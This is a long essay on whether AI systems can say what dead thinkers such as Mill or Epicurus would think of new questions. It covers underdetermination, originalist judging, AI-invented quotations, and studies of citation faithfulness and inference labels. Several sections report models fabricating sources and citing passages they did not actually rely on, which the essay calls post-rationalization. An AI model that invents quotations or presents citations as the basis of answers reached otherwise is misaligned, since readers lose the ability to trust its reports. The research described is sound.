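### Theories, rules and cases nobody foresaw

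Philosophers of science call a closely related problem underdetermination. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. The physicist needs further assumptions to derive a prediction, and if the prediction fails, the result does not show whether to give up the hypothesis or one of those assumptions. W. V. O. Quine extended the point in 1951, arguing that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs.

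Astronomy offers two examples. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated its position, where astronomers found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier again assumed an unseen planet, but there wasn't one. Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's replaced it in 1915. In each case, the orbit alone was consistent with either an unseen planet or a faulty theory, and choosing between them required an assumption about what else was in the sky.

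A quotation from Mill, like the orbit of Uranus, fits different conclusions depending on the assumptions combined with it. Some extrapolations are still better than others, because two theories can both fit the evidence without being equally reasonable. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued this in 1990 against people who drew relativist conclusions from Duhem and Quine. Readers can therefore reject an assumption that is silly. But astronomers could check for Neptune with a telescope, and no comparable observation can show what Mill would have said about a new question.

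A different reply is that some thinkers provided for cases they could not foresee by stating a general rule. Mill, for example, offered one very simple principle, that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others, and he clearly meant it to apply beyond the controversies of 1859. If the record contains the rule, perhaps an AI only needs to apply it.

The classic difficulty for this reply comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher trains a pupil to add two, and the pupil does it correctly up to 1,000. Then he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he was going on in the same way. In 1982, Saul Kripke sharpened the example by describing someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Every sum she has done fits addition, but it also fits "quaddition", an operation that agrees with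 addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Asked for 68 plus 57, she says 125. Kripke asked what fact about her past makes 125, rather than 5, the answer that agrees with what she meant by "plus".

Wittgenstein didn't intend his example to make people doubt arithmetic, and it rarely does. People learn to add through training, agree on how to continue, and correct one another's mistakes. The example matters for Mill because users want answers about cases where that agreement is missing. Everyone who understands the harm principle would apply it the same way to a man who burns down his neighbor's barn, but there is no settled practice for applying it to a recommendation algorithm.

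The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made much the same distinction in 1958 with a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car. Hart also asked about bicycles, roller skates and toy automobiles. The word "vehicle" does not settle whether the rule covers them, so someone has to decide what the rule is for.

Mill knew that his principle needed this kind of help. In the last chapter of *On Liberty* he applied it to a series of practical questions, and he called the results "not so much applications, as specimens of application." He thought, for example, that a state could forbid couples to marry unless they showed that they could support a family. A reader who had only the harm principle might well have guessed the opposite, since marriage looks like a couple's own business. Mill's bridge premise was a belief from his economics, that in an overpopulated country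 each additional child drives down the wages of everyone who works for a living. An answer about marriage law can cite that belief because Mill wrote it down. He wrote nothing comparable for platforms, so a model that applies the principle to them must supply its own premises about what a false post does to people.

### Applying the founders' words to new technology

American judges have argued about this problem for years because they have to apply an eighteenth-century constitution to things its framers never saw. The best-known exchange came in 2010, when the Supreme Court heard a challenge to a California law against selling violent video games to children. Justice Antonin Scalia told the state's lawyer that nobody had ever understood free speech to exclude portrayals of violence. Menashi, who was clerking for Justice Samuel Alito at the time, recalls in *The Prudent Judge* (2023) that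 Alito interrupted to say Scalia wanted to know "what James Madison thought about video games." Scalia answered that he wanted to know what Madison thought about violence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court appears split on California video game violence law* (2010), Alito later called it "entirely artificial" to decide the question by guessing at the founders' view of a medium they had not envisioned.

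Scalia's answer avoids guessing about Madison by treating the game as a portrayal of violence, a subject on which there is eighteenth-century evidence. But a violent game sold to a twelve-year-old is also speech to a child. When the Court struck the law down in 2011, Scalia wrote for the majority and Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the founders' idea of free speech did not include a right to address children without going through their parents. Both men relied on founding-era history but disagreed about which feature of the game that history should cover, and they could not have resolved that disagreement with any document from 1791.

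A writer on SCOTUSblog uses the 2010 exchange to separate interpreting a rule from applying it. In the writer's view, an originalist, a judge who gives the Constitution the meaning it had when the public adopted it, takes a legal rule from the past and applies it to the present. He does not ask how the founding generation would have decided the case. This approach is sensible for judges, whose job is to say what the law requires. It does not help someone who asks an AI system what Mill would say, because that is the kind of question the judge sets aside. The user could set it aside too and ask what Mill's principles imply.

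Even judges who follow the rule can reach opposite results from the same words. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police looking for a bank robber obtained Google's records of which phones were within 150 meters of a Virginia credit union around the time of the robbery. The Fourth Amendment, in force since 1791, protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches. The justices had to decide whether getting the phone records was a search, and six of the nine held that it was.

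Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five members of the U.S. Supreme Court, read the Amendment as protecting privacy against overly intrusive surveillance. She wrote of Google's store of locations, "That database is new, but the principle covering it is not." Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but rejected her reasoning. He concluded that the records were an electronic diary that belonged to Chatrie, and so were among his "effects", a word that meant personal property at the founding. In a part of his dissent that no other justice joined, Alito imagined that Chatrie had gone on road trips and let a travel agency keep a record of them. Under the law of the country's first century, he argued, a grand jury could have demanded the agency's records, and nobody would have called the demand a search.

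Gorsuch and Alito both claimed to follow the traditional approach. Gorsuch compared the data to a diary and Alito compared it to an agency's files, and the verdict largely follows from whichever comparison a reader accepts. To support his, Gorsuch pointed to Google's agreement with its users, which called the data "your" information, and to a Virginia statute that classifies computer data as property. Those are good reasons for a judge, but they are facts about the twenty-first century. Gorsuch acknowledged this, writing that the Amendment's terms "can bear more applications than its drafters might have expected or intended." Dorf on Law's *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine* (2026) likewise praises the majority for keeping the Amendment's original spirit while updating it. A court has the authority to update a rule, and a vote of its members settles the case for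 practical purposes, but no one has the authority to update Mill's views.

Language models acting as judges are sensitive to the same choices. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to act as a Supreme Court justice and decide whether all bans on elective abortion before a fetus is viable are unconstitutional. Both models answered no when the instructions only told them to be an originalist. They answered yes when a longer description of originalism explained that original meaning is often unsettled, and that it counts as settled only where at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognized it. The Constitution and the name of the method were the same in both cases. Both models also reversed all their decisions, with no change to the constitutional text, when the researchers gave them standard counterarguments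 and asked for a rewrite.

Coan and Surden draw from this a "law of conservation of judgment", under which a value judgment removed from one stage of interpretation reappears at another. Their test was small, used models from 2024, was meant only as an illustration, and concerned a constitution rather than a thinker. Still, "answer as an originalist" is a fairly specific instruction by the standards of the field, and adding detail to it reversed the verdict. "Answer as Mill" specifies much less about method, so the model probably has more to fill in.

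Scholars, like judges, extrapolate regularly, and many of them do it well, so the argument about bridge premises does not show that nobody could ever have good grounds for a claim about what Mill would have said. Scholars argue for the bridge premise instead of relying on the quotation alone. Niesen did so when he classed Holocaust denial as a false statement of fact, and a critic who thinks Mill drew the line elsewhere knows which premise to dispute. Such an argument starts with the quotation, but most of its support comes from the reasons for thinking that the old and new cases are alike, and from how well those reasons survive other people's objections.

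An AI answer could also state and defend its bridge premise, the assumption that connects the quoted passages to the new question, but a requirement to cite passages doesn't cover this. Five accurate citations would meet the requirement even if the premise went unstated. Readers would have far more to judge in an answer that cited one passage, stated the premise and defended it in a paragraph.

### What LucretiusGPT can teach

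The best case for asking what dead philosophers would say about new questions is that it can be a good way to study their philosophy. Kelly Truelove trained a language model, LucretiusGPT, on the work of Lucretius, the Roman poet who set out the philosophy of Epicurus in *De Rerum Natura*. According to Daily Nous' *AI As History of Philosophy Tool*, he gave it four thought experiments from a 2020 survey of philosophers and asked what position Epicurus would have favored on each. One was whether you should plug into the experience machine, which Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine can give you any experience you like, and from the inside you can't tell that none of it is real.

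LucretiusGPT's answer was that Epicurus would probably refuse the machine, even though he held that pleasure is the highest good. Its reasons were that the machine offers only an illusion of pleasure, whereas Epicurus wanted genuine tranquility and valued a true understanding of nature. The answer is plausible, but connecting Epicurus's views to the machine requires the premise that tranquility is genuine only if it rests on true beliefs.

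Epicurus's own sayings give some reason to doubt that premise. In the tenth of his Principal Doctrines he wrote that if the things that please dissolute people freed them from fear of the heavens, death and pain, and taught them the limits of desire, he would not fault them. In the next he wrote that people who had never suffered from such fears would not need natural science. Both suggest that he valued the truth about nature because it cures fear. If the machine cured fear just as well, perhaps he should have plugged in. A defender of LucretiusGPT's verdict could reply that Epicurus also prized friendship and safety from other people, and that someone in the machine has no real friends and is at the mercy of whoever runs it. Modern Epicureans have the same dispute. Cassius (2026), in *Revisiting Issues of The Use of AI in Epicurean Philosophy*, refers to "our Experience machine PD10 argument"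 as one that forum members have had before.

None of this is evidence of what Epicurus would have said. LucretiusGPT is even further removed from him, since Lucretius wrote some two centuries after Epicurus died. But the exercise does clarify his philosophy. Epicurus thought that peace of mind and a correct view of nature went together, so he never had to say which he would keep if he could have only one. Nozick's experience machine forces that choice. A student who works through LucretiusGPT's answer and then looks for passages against it will see that Epicurean ethics leaves the choice unsettled, and will understand the Principal Doctrines better even if the answer is wrong.

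Philosophers who commented on the Daily Nous post disagreed about whether this was worthwhile. One, who signed as P.D., objected that extending a historical figure's views to things he never thought about is original philosophy inspired by him, and that people shouldn't hand it to an algorithm. Kenny Easwaran, answering a different critic, argued that a good objection is good whoever or whatever produced it, because readers of philosophy evaluate the argument and don't rely on the author's authority. P.D. is right that such extensions are original philosophy, so Easwaran's defense works only for readers who treat an AI's answer as an argument. Someone who accepts the answer because they think Epicurus would have said it is relying on an authority that the answer doesn't have.

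LucretiusGPT was also useful when it got Lucretius wrong. Daily Nous' *Philosophical Uses for LLMs* describes an earlier exercise in which Truelove had it plan and write an extension of *De Rerum Natura* covering modern science and technology. He then pointed out that its addition had a clear conclusion and even an epilogue, whereas the original ends abruptly. Lucretius's last lines describe grieving families fighting over funeral pyres during a plague in Athens, and scholars still argue about whether he meant to stop there. A reader who noticed the difference would have a good question about the poem and could start investigating it in the text.

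## Citations that support a claim and citations the model used

The argument about bridge premises was based on the assumption that the passages in an AI answer are real and accurately quoted, which isn't always true. Someone checking a citation needs to find out whether the passage exists, whether the answer quotes it correctly, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and whether the model relied on it to write that sentence. Support and reliance are easy to confuse because a passage that supports a sentence looks like its source. Researchers call reliance "citation faithfulness", and a passage can fully support a sentence even if the model didn't use it to write that sentence.

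### Quotations that nobody said

In September 2025 Petra De Sutter, the new rector of Ghent University, used quotations in her opening speech that an AI system had made up. She quoted Einstein as saying at the Sorbonne in 1929 that "dogma is the enemy of progress," and she quoted a rectorial address that the philosopher Hans Jonas supposedly gave at the University of Munich in 1979. Einstein never said those words, and Jonas was never rector in Munich, according to Erasmus Magazine's *If the rector can spout AI nonsense, then so can everyone else*. Journalists from the Belgian outlet Apache found the errors, as reported in The Brussels Times' *UGent chancellor Petra De Sutter caught using AI in opening speech*, and the university corrected them. De Sutter then gave up an honorary doctorate she was about to receive in Amsterdam, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Rector Ghent University withdraws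 from UvA honorary doctorate after AI speech* (2026).

Editors don't reliably catch such inventions. Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth that came out in May 2026, contained 26 faulty quotations. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, says that he used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine language, and that the book went through five rounds of editing. The editing caught dead links and quotations with no source but missed some errors that read cleanly, including lines attributed to a book by the neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett. Unlike Einstein and Jonas, Barrett could object, and she said that the lines do not appear in her book and "are also wrong", according to The Daily Beast's *Author Busted Using Fake AI-Generated Quotes in Book Critiquing AI*.

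Newer models still invent sources. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that the share of fabricated references ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across models. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of references matched no indexed paper and only 31.8% were right in every detail. These references were to medical papers, and a model probably has less trouble citing *On Liberty*, which appears often in its training data. But one of Mill's minor letters may be more like an obscure medical paper.

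In *On the Experience of Using Artificial Intelligence by a Historian of Philosophy*, Vadym Menzhulin (2025) describes questioning ChatGPT-4o over two days in July 2025. He had earlier asked it for a syllabus for a course he had designed on biography in the history of philosophy. The syllabus was well structured and even creative, but several of its sources did not exist, and he had to concentrate to spot them.

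Much of the trial concerned Menzhulin's own career, so he could check the answers from memory. ChatGPT put him on the editorial board of the journal *Sententiae*, where he had published but never served. When he agreed to let it look for its own errors, it replied that he might be one of the journal's experts, although the journal's website lists no such group. It also said it could invent a convincing Aristotle quotation. A chatbot's account of its own workings is weak evidence, and Menzhulin treated it as one more source to check. He concluded that readers need his discipline's ordinary method of going back to the text and its context. One man's conversation with a 2024 model can't establish how often current models go wrong, but it shows that an expert reading quickly can overlook an invented source in his own subject.

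In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026), a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, tested three chatbots on the wartime diary of a Japanese schoolgirl he calls Setsuko S. He had translated an excerpt from a privately printed edition that is not online. Setsuko spent the war in the Japanese countryside and read about the Battle of Saipan in a newspaper. Gemini Pro described her as a typist on Saipan and said her diary opened with "Now begins our cave life", a line from an unidentified soldier's diary that popular accounts of the battle often quote. ChatGPT gave several lines of false quotation. DeepSeek correctly answered that it knew of no public record of the diary.

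Sand thinks chatbots handle primary sources badly because they build answers from whatever is most popular. Most English writing that connects Japan with Saipan is about the battle, so the chatbots put Setsuko in it. In Gemini's answer, she also moved from pride and duty to disillusionment. But the entry Sand teaches ends with her hoping to be no weaker than the Japanese women who killed themselves on Saipan. If he is right about the cause, the invention was a form of projection, because it replaced an uncomfortable view with one that present-day readers sympathize with more easily.

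In *Philosophy and the robot overlords* (News For Wombats, 2026), the philosopher P.D. Magnus extends the argument to his own discipline, where it matters what Descartes actually wrote, though he concedes that there may be a way around the problem. Sand's test was one question about a text that the chatbots had almost certainly never seen, and DeepSeek's answer shows that a model need not make things up. The argument is strongest for models that answer from memory about little-known people, and much weaker for models that have been given the text.

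### Real words with the wrong wording, date or speaker

A model can also alter a real quotation. Rosenbaum says that AI "fixed" some of his quotations during editing. Even a small change of this kind can badly misrepresent a thinker. Suppose a model modernized "controversial misconduct", Mill's phrase for the unfair argument that he wanted the law to leave alone, to "misinformation". The sentence would read better, but the change would add the bridge premise to Mill's record, and he would appear to have answered the question about platforms in 1859.

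The Daily Beast reports that Rosenbaum's book also attributes a real quotation to the wrong source. It cites the writer Meredith Broussard's book *Artificial Unintelligence* for a line she said in a 2023 radio interview. This kind of error can misrepresent a thinker's views even when every word of the quotation is right. For example, an answer that cited *On Liberty*, published in 1859, for Mill's 1825 line about truth prevailing in the long run would misreport what he thought in 1859.

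The words may also belong to a biographer. The line "I will defend to the death your right to say it" is often attributed to Voltaire, but Evelyn Beatrice Hall wrote it in *The Friends of Voltaire* (1906) to sum up his attitude. She put it in quotation marks, which is probably why so many readers took it for his. A chatbot with access to her book could reproduce the line exactly and cite the right page, and a reader who looked it up would find what looked like a quotation from Voltaire.

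The design of Ask Jewish Lives creates the same risk, because a footnote to Klagsbrun's biography can show that Klagsbrun said something about Szold, but not that Szold said it about herself. When Menzhulin asked ChatGPT about its errors, it listed some that can remain after it has corrected itself, including indirect quotation presented as direct and interpretation that looks like doctrine.

### Accurate quotations that do not support the sentence

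Charles Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that the idea of natural selection forming the eye seems "absurd in the highest possible degree." In the next sentence, he explains that the difficulty is hardly real if a series of simpler eyes existed, each useful to its owner. Opponents of evolution have quoted the first sentence for generations. The quotation is accurate, but citing it to show that Darwin doubted his theory reverses his meaning.

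Outright reversals may be rare in current AI answers. A more common failure is a quotation that supports only part of the sentence. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models sections of four American medical guidelines and 222 questions answerable from them. The models had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Software compared each quotation with the source, and another model judged whether the quotations fully supported the claim. On a sample of 70 cases, that model's judgments agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

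Eleven of the fourteen models attached exact quotations to at least 90% of their claims, but full support was much less common. Claude Opus 5 had an exact quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The best model, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3%. Most of the shortfall came from claims that added something to the quotation. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from twelve weeks of pregnancy, but the passage it quoted recommended telling her about the aspirin without mentioning twelve weeks. In other claims, models changed "should" to "must" or applied advice about one group of patients to everyone.

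Much of the missing evidence was elsewhere in the sections the models had read. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search those sections for it, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Claude Opus 5 had often read text that supported its claims but quoted too little of it.

This test used medical guidelines, and its result may not carry over well to answers about thinkers. An answer might say "Mill thought that people should be free to publish false opinions, online as well as in print" and follow it with an accurate quotation about the press. The quotation supports everything except "online as well as". Searching his collected works would not turn up support for those words, because they are the bridge premise. The other errors carry over easily too. Mill wrote that someone who denounces corn-dealers to an angry mob "may justly incur punishment", which is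 weaker than saying that the state must punish him.

Gibson (2026), in *Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy*, describes a dispute over an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. A critic, Ognjen Arandjelović, alleged that the article contained fabricated citations and references that did not support its claims, and he saw both as signs of AI. The editor of the rival journal that published the criticism said that his journal's automated reference check would have stopped the article before peer review. Software can easily detect that a cited paper doesn't exist, but judging whether a real paper supports a philosophical claim usually takes someone who has read it.

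### Answers that come before their citations

A citation that fully supports a claim may not show how the model reached its answer. If a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Germany and gives it a document that names Berlin, the chatbot may read the answer in the document, or it may already know the answer from training and cite the document because the two agree. The reply looks the same either way. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, December 2024) named the second process post-rationalization. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with a retrieval system.) The paper defines a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal influence on it. Some systems write the answer first and then search for sources, so their citations are unfaithful by design.

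For a documented view, I think whether the citation supports the claim matters more than whether the model found it before or after forming its answer. A historian who remembers Mill's view and then looks up the page is doing much the same thing. The order matters more for an extrapolation, because no passage fully supports it, so a reader takes the citation partly as a sign of where the verdict came from. If the model drew its verdict from arguments on the internet and then found a suitable line in *On Liberty*, the citation hides that the model projected the verdict onto Mill.

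Wallat and colleagues tested Cohere's Command R+, a large model trained to answer from documents. They took short phrases from its answers, usually two to four words long, inserted them into other documents without any relevant context, and asked the same questions again. Among new answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time if it had previously judged that document relevant but not cited it, 55% if it had already cited it for something else, and 12% if the document was random. The experiment had no control to show how often the model would have cited the same documents without the added phrases.

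*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, September 2026) added that control. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, five passages per question and required it to end each sentence with exactly one citation. When asked who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a passage summarizing an episode of a Batman cartoon, and ran the question again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, even though the article about Ledger was still among the five.

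To find out how much the planted words caused, Khan and Bhuyan subtracted the rate at which the model cited the same passage without them:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The design of the researchers' main test makes the second term zero. They planted words only in passages that the model had not cited for that sentence. Removing the words restores the original input exactly, and the model always chose its most probable next word, so it would give its original answer again.

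The control made a large difference when the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. On one set of questions, the model cited the doctored passage somewhere in its new answer in 58 of 69 cases. It cited the passage in all 69 without the planted words, because the researchers had picked passages that it was already citing. The rate attributable to the planted words was therefore about −16 percentage points, though without the control the 58 cases would have looked like widespread post-rationalization. Counting only citations for the sentence whose words they had planted gave an attributable rate of +13 points for the same cases.

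They also swapped in passages from unrelated questions. Without planted words, the models cited these passages in only 17 of 7,625 cases, so the control barely changed the results in that condition.

The table gives the attributable rates from the main test, in percent. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are versions of the same base model that other researchers had trained to search for information by rewarding correct final answers.

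| Question set | Passages from | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the base model's results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits two of the three Wikipedia sets, but the rate on the third, QAMPARI, is closer to one in eleven. The rate on web pages is far lower, and the researchers can't tell whether the kind of text or the longer answers made the difference. The control is zero for this kind of planting, so it doesn't explain why these figures are so much lower than the 57% for Command R+. The two experiments used different models, chose the planted words differently and counted different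 sets of answers.

Training on correct answers did not make citations more faithful. The differences between the trained versions and the base model were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The one clear difference was that R-Search did 3 points worse on web pages. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, so a smaller improvement remains possible. Training probably didn't help because the reward depended only on the answer, not on whether the model cited the passage it had used. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding a penalty during training whenever a citation follows planted words.

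The results come from one family of 7-billion-parameter models, one prompt, and factual questions in English. The three trained versions used fixed passages instead of searching for their own. Once the researchers have planted the words, the passage does contain them, so a model told to use only the passages might cite it because it is following those instructions. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check by hand how often it happened. The test could also miss unfaithful citations, because a model that adds its citations afterwards may pick the right passage both times. So although the test shows that wording alone can lead a model to cite a passage, one in seven is not a reliable estimate of how many citations in an AI answer about Mill are unfaithful.

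*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) suggests why, using evidence from inside a model. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation. A signal that the same name appeared in both the document and the question had a strong effect, while the model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive influences. The decision to cite can therefore be partly separate from the process of answering. If larger models behave similarly, an answer about Mill and the press might cite a passage largely because it mentions the press. However, this study too used a small model and one-fact questions.

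A researcher could test more directly whether a model relies on the passages it cites from a thinker. Wallat and colleagues point out that if a citation is faithful, changing the relevant information in the document should change the answer or the way the model reaches it. The researcher could give a model the real *On Liberty* and an altered version in which Mill wants to punish the accusation against corn-dealers even when it appears in the press. With each version, the researcher would ask whether the government may punish the woman who posted about her supermarket. If the model cited the corn-dealer passage both times but gave the same verdict for the same reasons, the passage probably had little influence on the answer.

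### What exact quotation from a fixed edition can fix

Developers can largely prevent invented and altered quotations. They can choose an edition of Mill's works, have the model select passages from it, and have ordinary software copy those passages into the answer. Connecting a model to a database is not enough. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that the model can still corrupt records while it processes them. If the model copies the passages, software should compare every quotation with the edition. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, all 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed such a check, but only 69% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

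This is a good answer to part of Sand's complaint. A chatbot could quote Setsuko's own words if it had her diary in its library, or report that it had found nothing if it didn't. The approach would not help with people whose papers nobody has digitized.

Each quotation has to be checked against a specific edition. Darwin had shortened "absurd in the highest possible degree" to "absurd in the highest degree" by the sixth edition of the *Origin*, so software that compared quotations with that edition would reject an accurate quotation from 1859. An exact English quotation of Einstein's German or Epicurus's Greek gives the translator's words, so the answer should name the translator.

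A careful edition can also prevent some misleading quotations. Editors can record the date of each text and mark who is speaking, so that readers don't mistake the imagined critic in *On Liberty* for Mill, or Hall for Voltaire. The software can show the whole paragraph with the quoted line, which would make the sentence after Darwin's remark about the eye hard to miss. Somebody has to do the marking, and the marks for irony or a disputed dialogue by Plato would be interpretations.

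Exact quotation does less to ensure that a source supports a claim. When Zhang and colleagues told the models that quotations had to back every point of a claim, most models improved, but a gap remained. No edition contains a bridge premise that the thinker never wrote. Quotations may also make readers trust an answer more, even if they don't check them.

A model may also retrieve a passage without relying on it. The models in Khan and Bhuyan's experiment had the right passages available and still moved their citations to the wrong ones. A chatbot that answers the question about the woman's post could copy the corn-dealer passage perfectly from the best edition of *On Liberty*, even if it reached its verdict before using the passage.

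## Labelling the steps of inference

Inference labels should show a reader which sentences in an answer about Mill go further than its quotations, since she can't learn this just by checking the quotations. Each sentence gets one of four labels: documented view, interpretation, near extrapolation or far extrapolation. It helps to mark whether a documented view is a quotation or a paraphrase, because a paraphrase may have changed the meaning. If a verdict needs a bridge premise, the answer has to state that premise in its own sentence and mark it as something the thinker never wrote.

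### A labelled answer about Mill

The table gives a complete six-sentence answer to the question of whether Mill would have wanted governments to make online platforms remove false political claims.

| Label | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Documented view, 1859 (quotation) | In *On Liberty*, Mill wrote of a false opinion that "stifling it would be an evil still." |
| Documented view, 1825 (quotation) | In an article on libel, he saw "no corresponding reason for permitting the publication of false statements of fact." |
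| Interpretation (Niesen's; most scholars disagree) | When he wrote *On Liberty*, he still thought the law could treat false statements of fact differently from false opinions. |
| Near extrapolation | He would have opposed a law making newspapers withdraw opinions that a magistrate thought false. |
| Bridge premise (not in Mill) | A post on a platform is like a newspaper article, because people read it alone and can think before they act. |
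| Far extrapolation (needs the bridge premise) | He would have opposed a law making platforms remove false political opinions, but he might have accepted one limited to false statements of fact. |

Most readers can judge the bridge premise better than any other step in the inference. Someone who knows little about Mill has probably used social media, and may remember a false post that brought a crowd onto the street within the hour. She can then reject the premise, and doubt the verdict, without reading *On Liberty*.

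Suppose the model labels the last sentence an interpretation and changes nothing else. The reader would read the verdict as a claim about what Mill meant, which his other writings could confirm or refute. She would leave objections to Mill scholars, and her own experience of social media would seem irrelevant.

Rough numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose she is 90% confident that Mill would have opposed removing false opinions from platforms if a post is like a newspaper article, and 50% confident if it isn't. If she gives the premise a 60% chance, her confidence in that part of the verdict should be

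(0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.54 + 0.20 = 74%.

If the wrong label leads her to take the premise for granted, she will stay at 90%. The numbers are invented, but the whole difference comes from one wrong label.

### How reliably people and models sort sentences

Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested similar labels on ordinary factual text in *TROVE*, sorting 5,199 English and Chinese sentences from summaries and answers by how each one used its source. The main labels were quotation, compression (a summary or paraphrase) and inference. GPT-4o proposed the labels and eight graduate students reviewed them. On a sample that several students reviewed, their agreement about the label type ranged from 0.49 to 0.62, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. They agreed somewhat better about which source sentences were involved, at 0.60 to 0.74. Even this moderate agreement may be inflated, since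 the students all started from GPT-4o's suggestions.

GPT-4o did worse when it had to do the sorting itself. With a search step to find likely source sentences, it labelled 299 of 672 true inferences correctly and called 311 of them compression. In an answer about Mill, that mistake would present a conclusion about his views as a paraphrase of what he wrote. The model also called 533 quotations compression, so it may have favored the middle label. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may sort better.

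In *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models labelled their own sentences as they wrote, which is closer to what an answer about Mill would require. Another model scored the labels and their supporting evidence from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.33 for quotations, 1.09 for compression and 0.19 for inferences, although its prose scored 4.24. A small model that the researchers trained for the task scored 4.43 for quotations but only 1.40 for inferences. An answer got zero for inference if it had no inference label where the reference answer had one, so the low scores partly reflect inferences that the models left unmarked. These omissions still count against the models, because the main purpose of a label is to prevent unmarked inferences.

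Neither scheme separates interpretation from extrapolation. Wei and colleagues accepted an inference only if it followed from the sources, with some common sense allowed, and they revised or discarded examples that went further. Mill's supposed verdict on platforms would have failed that check, so these scores don't measure how well a model would label it. The scheme in *CiteEval* (2025) fits better because it separates sentences that retrieved passages support from those that follow only from earlier sentences in the answer and those that come from the model's own knowledge. In the Mill answer, these are the quotations, the verdict and the premise about newspapers, respectively.

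### Mixed sentences and lost labels

Many sentences contain more than one grade of claim. A sentence saying that Mill wanted people to be free to publish false opinions "online as well as in print" mixes a documented view with an extrapolation, so no single label fits it. Zhu and colleagues let a sentence have several labels, one for each source sentence it drew on.

Claimify, a system described in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), marks inferred material more readably, by putting it in square brackets. Given a question about celebrities' views on the Middle East and the sentence "John has called for peace", it may return "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]." In the same notation, "online as well as in print" would go in brackets. Brackets wouldn't help with "Mill opposed content moderation", because the modern concept is the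 whole object of the sentence, so the writer has to rewrite the sentence.

Labels can also disappear later in a conversation. A user might ask for a shorter version, or come back the next day and ask why Mill opposed removing posts. The answer may then present the extrapolation as fact.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar loss of hedges such as "may" and "suggests". Five models rewrote sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and another model judged whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. Depending on the model, 30% to 49% of the rewrites changed the level of certainty, and most models raised it more often than they lowered it. Among the medical sentences, 20% sounded more certain than the original after Claude Haiku 4.5 had paraphrased them once, and 40% did after five rounds. Telling the models to preserve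 certainty made increases about as rare as decreases, but around 40% of the scientific rewrites still changed it.

One advantage of a label over a hedge is that software can store it separately and print it whenever the sentence appears. But the label is lost once a user pastes the sentence from the chatbot into an essay. It is safer to state the premise in the sentence as well, such as "If a post is like a newspaper article, Mill would have opposed a law making platforms remove false opinions." A careless paraphrase could still drop the premise, but a user who copies the whole sentence will copy the premise too.

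### Speaking as a thinker and writing about one

An AI that answers in the first person as a historical figure has no natural place to label its inferences. At the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library, the Talk to TR exhibit has a life-size digital Roosevelt that answers visitors aloud. Close to 5,000 people used it in its first two weeks, in July 2026. *The Living Library* (Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues, 2026) explains how the exhibit handles subjects that Roosevelt, who died in 1919, never encountered. One model chooses a historical parallel from a catalog of 108 stories and writes a short rationale for it. A second model uses the story, the rationale and passages from the archive to answer in Roosevelt's voice.

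In their example, a visitor asks about social media. The rationale is that social media lets people address the public directly, as Roosevelt did through the mass-circulation press and the "bully pulpit" of the presidency. The digital Roosevelt then replies that newspapers were his bully pulpit, and that a citizen with a just cause and the means to speak can rouse the country.

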